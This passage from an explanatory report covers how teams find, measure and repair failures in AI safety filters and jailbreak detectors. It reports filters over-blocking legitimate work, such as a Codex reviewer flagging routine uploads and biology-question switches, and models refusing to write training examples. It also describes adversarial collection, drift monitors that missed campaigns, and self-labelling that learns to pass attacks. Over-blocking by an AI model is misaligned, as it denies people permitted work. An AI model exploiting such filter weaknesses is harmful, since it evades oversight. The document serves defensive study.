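Another way to find confident misses is to ask people to write them. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that it would judge safe. They retrained it on those messages and repeated the process with the new version, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

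Each worker could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, so the classifier was getting harder to fool. In a sample of 100 messages from each method, 13% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, but none of the first-round adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages also used negation and figurative language about twice as often.

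| Classifier's F1 score on | Original | Trained on ordinary offensive messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier was bound to score zero because every adversarial message had to fool it to enter the dataset, so the score doesn't mean it was useless. Comparing the two retrained classifiers is fairer, and it shows that the adversarial messages clearly helped against this kind of attack.

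But they also made the classifier worse on ordinary comments. Its recall on Wikipedia rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as before. The harmless training messages that accompanied the attacks came from friendly small talk between strangers. Few would have resembled the attacks, so they would have done little to help the classifier tell harmful comments from similar harmless ones.

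Vidgen and colleagues addressed this by pairing texts. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half the entries were altered versions of others, usually with the opposite label. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests that each target one skill, rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last.

In the second round, the incentive to fool the classifier as often as possible led annotators to write many copies of one sentence with only the group's name changed. The classifier soon learned the template, so the copies added little, and the researchers banned them. Other entries were too artificial to resemble real posts. For the third round, annotators drew on real hateful posts, and agreement on the labels fell from 0.82 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, perhaps partly because more of the new entries expressed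 hate subtly. A team that wants realistic failures has to plan for more review, because they are harder to label.

Later research outside moderation suggests that collecting adversarial examples over many rounds improves models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds of collection for a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary examples. However, *Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for such collection, recommends mixing adversarial with ordinary data in training and testing on both. This fits the loss of precision in Dinan and colleagues' experiment.

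### Choosing the hardest examples

When a team already has a pool of labelled recent items, it still has to decide which of them to train on. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested one answer in *DriftGuard*, a system that links drift monitoring to retraining. It compares recent comments with older ones through five monitors:

- the distance between the two sets' distributions of short character sequences
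- the rate and average severity of attacks on people's identity
- the classifier's average uncertainty
- its average toxicity score and the share of comments it flags
- the share of all comments that are toxic but missed

If any monitor exceeds its limit, the system retrains the classifier on a "hard mix" of 800 examples. Of these, 35% are the toxic comments with the lowest scores, which the classifier is most likely to miss. Another 25% are likely misses that attack someone's identity, 25% are harmless comments with high scores, and 15% are borderline cases.

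One test applied a classifier trained on earlier news-site comments to comments from 2017. Only the identity monitor and the monitor of missed comments raised an alarm, and both relied on human labels. The three monitors that used only the text or the classifier's scores stayed below their limits. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs to track specific harms as well as overall change. The result also suggests that a team without labels would have received no alarm.

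The other test moved a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to the hate speech that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote. In the table, "balanced" means 800 random examples split evenly between toxic and harmless. The shares of harmless comments flagged are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| | Later news comments: recall | Harmless flagged | Adversarial hate speech: recall | Harmless flagged |
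|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | about 22% | 71.1% | about 63% |
| Random balanced examples | 85.0% | about 20% | 81.7% | about 70% |
| Hard mix | 87.8% | about 21% | 85.2% | about 71% |

Random examples produced most of the improvement on the adversarial posts, so updating the filters at all mattered more than choosing the hardest cases. The updated filters still flagged about 70% of the harmless posts in that set, which is far too many for practical use.

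Even the smaller advantage of the hard mix over random examples is uncertain. The paper also reports each classifier's missed comments as a share of all comments, and for random examples this share is too low to match the reported recall. If the share is correct, random examples gave a recall of 90% on news comments and 86% on hate speech, slightly better than the hard mix. The researchers also set every threshold to target 85% recall, so differences in recall partly reflect how far each classifier was from that target.

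The method requires more labelled data than the 800 examples it selects. It looks for toxic comments with low scores, so the comments must already be labelled as toxic or not. In the hate speech test, it chose its 800 examples from 1,500 labelled posts and used another 1,500 to set the threshold. In live use, the team would have to label a similar pool first, and to build it they would again have to find rare violations.

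### Synthetic examples or real ones?

A language model can write thousands of examples in an afternoon without exposing anyone's conversations. Markov and colleagues measured how well this worked at OpenAI in 2022. They trained classifiers on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 synthetic examples, then 60,000 labelled items from production. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1.

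| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Production data improved results in every category, and for self-harm it turned a nearly useless classifier into a reasonable one. Comparing it with the synthetic examples isn't entirely fair, because many of those had a narrower purpose. An earlier classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the researchers filled insulting templates with the names of either groups or objects, such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor the group is hateful by itself. Of the four categories in the table, the synthetic examples helped most with hate.

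Adding many synthetic examples with poor labels made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones, and gave each the label its prompt had asked for. When people labelled the generated texts instead, the examples helped with rare categories.

Language models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic trained its earlier filters on examples generated from written rules. But writing well doesn't enable a model to predict which phrasings users will come up with next. Safety-trained models may also refuse to write the most harmful examples, which leaves gaps in the training data. Pal and colleagues used templates for many of their attacks after a leading model declined to write them, and Karne lost 29 requests to refusals. Real misses show a team where the filter is weak, and synthetic examples are best used to supplement them with new wordings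 and matched harmless versions. To check that a synthetic variant still represents the failure, the team can run it through the old filter, which should miss it too.

### Who gets to read the conversations

Missed harmful content comes from real people's messages, and a failure set gathers the most sensitive of them in one place. OpenAI masked personal information before labelling and did not publish its production test data, for privacy and legal reasons. Uber keeps raw text out of its routine monitoring. For repairs, it retains a sample with details removed, restricted access and a deletion date.

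These protections can make the data less useful. Masking can remove the evidence of harm, for example if a threat depends on whom it names, and the team can't relabel deleted conversations after a policy change. A team can keep a rewritten version that preserves the failure without the person's details, but this version has some of the weaknesses of synthetic data.

The law restricts images of child sexual abuse far more tightly than other harmful content. Possessing them is a crime in the United States and many other countries, so a company can't simply store them in a failure set to improve its filter. US providers must report apparent cases they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Teams can keep a hash, a number calculated from an image that lets software recognise copies of it. But they can't use hashes to train a classifier to recognise new images, so the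 usual cycle of collecting and retraining is largely unavailable for one of the most serious harms.

Labelling can also harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Vidgen and colleagues kept their team to 20 people partly so they could train and protect them properly, and they acknowledge that such a small group can bias the data. Automated labelling removes much of this work, but people still have to check the labels.

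A serious objection to reading users' conversations at all is that people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst moments, often assuming nobody else will read it. In the example of a million messages, a reviewer who reads messages the filter passed at random goes through about 4,900 harmless ones for every harmful one it missed. If users know that reviewers read their messages, those who most need help may stop asking for it. Reading only volunteers' conversations would avoid the consent problem, but people who plan to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer.

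But missed harmful content hurts people who have no say in the chatbot's privacy settings, such as the woman who receives the note. OpenAI's results show how badly a filter can perform without real traffic. Anthropic could assess its 133 million unfiltered exchanges only because it still had the transcripts.

It is easier to reduce how many messages people read than to avoid human reading entirely. In the earlier risk-sampling example, one in 125 messages just below the threshold was a miss, so searching there exposes about 40 times fewer harmless messages for each miss found. A model can also read the messages first and pass on only those it flags. Neither method finds harmful messages that the models confidently score as harmless, so some people will still have to read a small random sample. That intrusion is easier to justify if the company tells users about it, masks the messages and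 uses them for nothing else.

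## Updating the filter and testing the repair

Once a team knows what its filter misses, it can repair the filter in several ways, of which retraining is usually the slowest. Any repair can make the filter worse at something it used to do well, so the team has to test each update on more than the failure that prompted it.

### Five ways to change a filter

The times in the table are rough and assume that the team has already found and labelled the failures.

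| Change | Time | What it takes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Minutes | Stored harmless messages to check the new false positive rate | More over-blocks or more misses |
| Add a rule | Minutes to hours | Someone to write and test it | Blocks harmless content that fits the rule, misses rewordings |
| Rewrite the policy text the filter reads | Hours | Labelled examples and a reviewer | New wording changes verdicts on unrelated content |
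| Add a small correcting layer | Hours | A few hundred labels and access to the filter's activations | Copies the labeller's mistakes |
| Retrain the filter | A day to several weeks | Thousands of examples and computing time | Over-blocks, or loses older categories |

Moving the threshold helps only with misses that scored just below it. Rules can catch others and are quick to write, but they tend to be narrow. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested a filter that checks the actions of AI agents, models that can use tools such as email. Its 46 fixed rules caught only one of 27 attacks in a benchmark where the agents had unfamiliar tools. A general-purpose language model with a short prompt caught 16. In another test, the filter wrongly blocked five of 150 harmless cases, all because of one rule.

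If the filter is a language model that reads its policy, the team can change the policy text instead. At Uber, Pal and colleagues distribute each new list of permitted requests as a configuration file, so they can update one assistant's filter without changing the model that all the assistants share.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a small filter for its customers' chatbots. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did the work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The remaining one, an attack in a language with little training text, went to human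 staff after two failed attempts.

### Repairs that cause new errors

Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of permitted ones. The filter then missed 2.0% of forbidden messages, down from 4.7%, but blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones, up from 3.6%. About half of their test messages were forbidden. On the service where 1,000 of a million daily messages are harmful, the same changes in error rates would mean that the filter catches 27 more harmful messages a day and blocks about 46,000 more harmless ones.

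A change of wording can do similar damage. Vaughan (2026) describes a July 2026 update to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that changed the prompt of its safety reviewer. The reviewer then misclassified developers' routine uploads to their own private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the change within four days. In its developer guidance, *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI warns that its filters may occasionally flag legitimate work and offers wider access to users who verify their identity.

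Other production updates have aimed to reduce over-blocking. Anthropic's first filters of the current type refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited their use, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The newest version in their study flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a similar correction in August. When the filter flags a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. In the company's tests, the update made these switches about 85% less frequent, a large gain for students and doctors. But like any block rate, this figure doesn't measure whether more harmful requests now get through.

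An update can weaken a filter against threats that the team does not yet know about and so cannot test for. In Sangfor's fifth round, an extra training step raised the filter's F1 score in all five categories it had learned so far. On the threat that would prompt the sixth round, the same step lowered the score from 73.2 to 68.7.

### What an acceptance gate measures

An acceptance gate is a test on unseen labelled items that an update must pass before release. Sangfor's gate uses the F1 score on the new threat and the largest loss in any older category.

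- If the new score is below 90, the system generates new training data and starts again.
- If the new score is at least 95 and no older category has lost more than 5 points, the update can go ahead.
- In all other cases, the filter gets extra training and repeats the test.

The limit on losses is sensible, but Sangfor measures them against the version currently in use. A category could lose 4 points in each of six updates, 24 points in all, and every update would pass. That hasn't happened so far. The score on the first threat stayed between 95.2 and 96.7 through all six versions, probably because each round of retraining includes the examples from all earlier rounds. A second limit, measured against a fixed early version, would rule out a slow decline.

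F1 also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are missed harmful items or blocked harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter can score 95 while blocking 5% of the harmless items. If the harmless test items resembled ordinary messages, the same filter would block about 50,000 harmless messages a day on the example service. Setting separate limits for recall and the false positive rate avoids this problem.

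Pal and colleagues use three sets of test items: clear cases that the filter should never get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. An update must pass all three, and someone who did not write it must approve it. The live sample matters because the other two contain only what the team thought to include.

A gate needs many harmful items to measure recall well. With 50 harmful items and 80% recall, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so the gate can't reliably detect a 5-point loss. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 400 harmful items. Harmless items are much easier to collect, so a gate usually measures over-blocking more precisely than misses.

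### Shadow running

Even a good test set differs from live traffic, so shadow running tests the new filter on live messages. The system records the new filter's verdicts, but only the old filter's verdicts take effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this method on updates to embodied agents, such as robots, and found that 40% of the faults caught before activation appeared only in shadow running. The share may be different for safety filters.

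Shadow running can also show how an update changes the number of misses without a full audit. If both filters pass a harmful message, it is a miss for both and doesn't affect the difference between them. The team only needs to label the messages on which they disagree. Suppose there are 1,500 of these in a day:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new filter blocks | 120 | 900 |
| Only the old filter blocks | 20 | 460 |

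The new filter has 100 fewer misses and 440 more over-blocks. At 30 seconds a message, the labelling takes about 12 hours, compared with over 2,500 hours for the random audit in the earlier example. The team still doesn't know whether misses fell from 200 to 100 or from 2,000 to 1,900.

Without labels, disagreements between the filters don't show which one is right. Pal and colleagues therefore use them to choose messages for review and never report them as an error rate.

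Zhang and Jiang ran their filter in shadow mode for 11 days alongside an older set of rules. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 agent actions, as expected when most actions are harmless. The new filter flagged 157 actions that the researchers say the rules had missed, and it flagged four others by mistake. These 161 actions account for nearly all the disagreements, so the new filter seems to have passed almost nothing that the old rules blocked.

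The evidence that the 157 actions were real misses is weak. The first author, who had built the filter, reviewed only a sample of them and knew what the filter had decided. The review would have been much more convincing if the reviewer had not seen the verdicts, a precaution Uber takes with its labelling model, and if the sample had also included actions that both systems passed.

Shadow running also can't show how people react to the new filter. People may reword a request if the filter blocks it, but in shadow mode they receive an answer and move on.

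### Limited release and rollback

To observe these reactions, a team can first let the new filter act on a small share of traffic (a canary release). A 1% release on the example service covers 10,000 messages a day. If the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, over-blocks rise from about 100 to 200, which the team will notice within a day. Only about ten of the messages are harmful, so a fall in recall from 80% to 60% adds two misses a day. A limited release therefore protects mainly against over-blocking.

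Staged tests also delay good updates. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured the effect on 13 data streams, none of them from safety filters. They gave a system one point for each correct prediction and deducted points for retraining, alerting staff and rolling back. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, the system scored higher without the staged test on 11 of the 13 streams. When the penalty was larger, the full system outscored three simpler policies on four streams. Those policies were never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining after every alarm.

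These results are a good reason to use short tests when updates are easy to make. But the scoring gives every error the same weight, and missing content that leads to serious harm is far worse than blocking one homework question. A faulty filter update can also affect every user at once, as the Codex change could have.

If an update goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform that makes this immediate by running old and new filters side by side and routing each customer's requests to one or the other.

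Rolling back a filter may require restoring more than the classifier. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording and restoring everything a model depends on. For a filter, that includes the threshold and the policy text. A probe also depends on the protected model's version, so restoring last month's probe after a model update could leave its threshold far from the right value. Rolling back also reopens the gap the update was meant to close, so the team may need a temporary rule until the next attempt.

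### Separate estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

*Regime-Conditional Verification*, by Thiago Sandoval and Ufuk Topcu, tests a full cycle from alarm to repair. Their method leaves the filter unchanged and adds a small layer that estimates how likely each verdict is to be wrong. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the layer reverses the verdict.

The layer reads the filter's activations, z, and computes

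P(verdict is wrong) = σ(w · z + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. It has one set of weights w and b for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only if the filter missed a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict only if it blocked something harmless. The signs of these errors differ. An implied threat may reveal a miss, while a medical setting may reveal that an alarming word is harmless. A single set of weights would have to serve both purposes.

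Sandoval and Topcu compared separate and shared weights for three filters on two public collections of prompts and replies, using ten random splits of each collection. In all 60 comparisons, separate weights produced decisions that matched the policy more often. GPT-5-Nano, a language model, applied the written policy to create the labels for training and for most of the tests. The table shows the layer's effect, and its "people" column uses the collections' own human labels instead.

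| Filter and data | Agreement with the model's labels | Agreement with people | Misses caught | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
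| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with the human labels fell in two of the six cases. In both, the filter had matched those labels more closely than the labelling model, GPT-5-Nano, did, so the layer had learned some of GPT-5-Nano's errors.

With access to the filter's activations, the layer caught 70% of Llama Guard 3's misses on PKU-SafeRLHF, while a version that read only the filter's final score caught 22%. Most misses have a confident "safe" score, which gives little sign of an error, but the activations still hold information that the filter didn't use. Customers whose filter returns only a score or a verdict therefore can't get the layer's full benefit.

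### From alarm to repair

The system also uses these estimates to monitor for drift. For each type of verdict, it counts the verdicts that look doubtful and uses a CUSUM test to add up any excess over the normal rate. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns, each made of content from one harm category that the layer hadn't trained on. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

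The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each campaign. At the median, the alarm came about 7,300 items after the campaign began, when the campaign had reached 11.5% of traffic. By comparison, all harmful messages together make up 0.1% of traffic on the example service. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without a campaign. A service with a million messages a day handles about 50 streams of that length, so it would get around eight false alarms a day unless the team set a stricter limit.

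A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the filter's ordinary scores also detected every campaign, at a median of 13.4% and with no false alarms. The extra layer is therefore mainly useful for the repair.

An alarm starts an audit. The team labels 300 recent items, uses them to refit the layer, and tests the new layer on 300 other items. The new layer passes if its recall is no more than 5 percentage points below the level before the drift and its false positive rate is no more than 5 points above. If it fails, the team labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times. If those attempts also fail, the team retrains the filter itself.

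Of 100 episodes of drift, 79 ended with a layer that passed the gate, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels, including those for the gate. Recall on the gate's items rose in only 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. In the other 35, the old layer also met the recall requirement, since the new one did no better and still passed. The gate checks whether the system is good enough, which is a reasonable condition for release, but passing it doesn't mean that the update repaired anything. A team that wants to know whether it did should also require the new version to beat the old one on the same items.

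The gate is also small. In one episode it contained 47 harmful items, and recall before the drift had been 81%. By a simple binomial calculation, a layer whose true recall had dropped to 70% would still pass about one time in five, and a layer whose recall had not changed would fail about one time in six.

The layer failed the gate 13 times in a version of the experiment that had no limit on labels and used all 3,720 available. Sandoval and Topcu then retrained the filter on 480 of the labelled items, in five separate runs, and tested each version on 2,820 other items. The standard required a recall of at least 76.1% and a false positive rate of at most 6.9%.

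| | Recall | Harmless content blocked | Meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 76.4% | 4.7% | Yes |
| Original filter with refitted layer | 78.4% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Retrained filter | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | In one run of five |
| Retrained filter with refitted layer | 79.2% | 3.3% | In all five runs |

After retraining, the filter caught more harm but usually blocked too much. Refitting the layer corrected this, though it lowered recall somewhat. In the larger test, the original filter met the standard with only its layer refitted, so the team could have avoided retraining.

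More labels rarely helped. Without the limit, 87 of the 100 episodes passed, and in the other 13, recall typically didn't change between the first 300 labels and the last. A layer this simple can only use distinctions that the filter already makes internally.

### Campaigns that raised no alarm

Real filters face one change after another, so Sandoval and Topcu also ran five chains of campaigns. After each repair, they added the latest campaign to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic, at the share of traffic it had reached when the alarm was raised. Without this step, the monitor would keep raising alarms about a problem the team had already dealt with.

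The chains produced 12 accepted repairs. Three chains ended when the layer could no longer pass the gate. The other two ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, one of fraud and one of material harm. Both categories had triggered an alarm in all ten runs when they came first. By the time they appeared in the chains, earlier campaigns made up 54% and 43% of what the monitor treated as normal. Doubtful verdicts were already common, and the new campaign didn't add enough of them to stand out.

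Without an alarm, there was no audit, and so no labels for judging whether the campaign had done any harm. An operator can avoid this problem by auditing on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms.

The experiments may make repair look easier than it is. They used English exchanges with a single prompt and reply, tested monitoring and repair on only one filter, and introduced one category at a time at a steadily rising rate. The audits also drew on a pool with the same share of campaign material as the traffic at the time of the alarm, whereas a live team would have to find that material first.

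### Can a filter label its own training data?

Human labels are the expensive part of every repair described so far. Piet and colleagues had found that their jailbreak detector got worse within months if left unchanged, so they tested whether it could be kept up to date without new human labels. They trained it on one month of human-labelled prompts from 2023, then had it label each following week's prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same result as retraining with human labels.

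The argument for self-labelling depends on four premises. The first version of the filter must label accurately. New attacks must resemble earlier ones closely enough for the current version to recognise them. Wrong labels must not build up from one round to the next. The policy must also stay the same, because the old filter will label everything by the old rules. If all four hold, the filter's own labels are nearly as good as human ones and cost nothing.

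Piet and colleagues varied the conditions, which puts the premises about accuracy, resemblance and accumulating errors to the test. The table shows recall.

| Initial human labels and retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
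| One week, every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| One month, weekly, smaller model | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, only the final layer trained | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Self-labelling lost much of its benefit when it started from only a week of human labels, and all of it when retraining was less frequent. In the last row, it left the detector worse than no retraining would have. Human labels worked well under every condition, so the retraining itself wasn't the problem. Only the first row comes from repeated runs, so the small differences in the other rows are uncertain.

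The data also suited the method. Piet and colleagues built 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts from 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. A template that a detector recognised in March would often reappear in April.

Jailbreaks made up 17% of the prompts. With a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts that the detector labelled as jailbreaks were jailbreaks. On the example service, where one message in 1,000 is harmful, the same detector would label 997 harmful and 999 harmless messages as violations each day, so about half of its new "harmful" training examples would be wrong.

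The assumption that new attacks resemble old ones fails when the filter confidently classifies an attack as safe. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Self-labelling would have added the rest to the training data as harmless examples, and the next version would learn to pass them, probably with more confidence than before.

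To correct such labels, a team needs evidence that doesn't come from the filter. Sangfor has people confirm every new threat before retraining starts, partly to make it harder for attackers to feed the system false examples. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that ignores a prompt's wording and tests its effect on a model. It starts with prompts whose replies a separate moderation service flags as harmful. On the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that drew harmful replies. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. That is too many for automatic retraining on a large service, so the researchers suggest using the detector to find new threats for people to examine.
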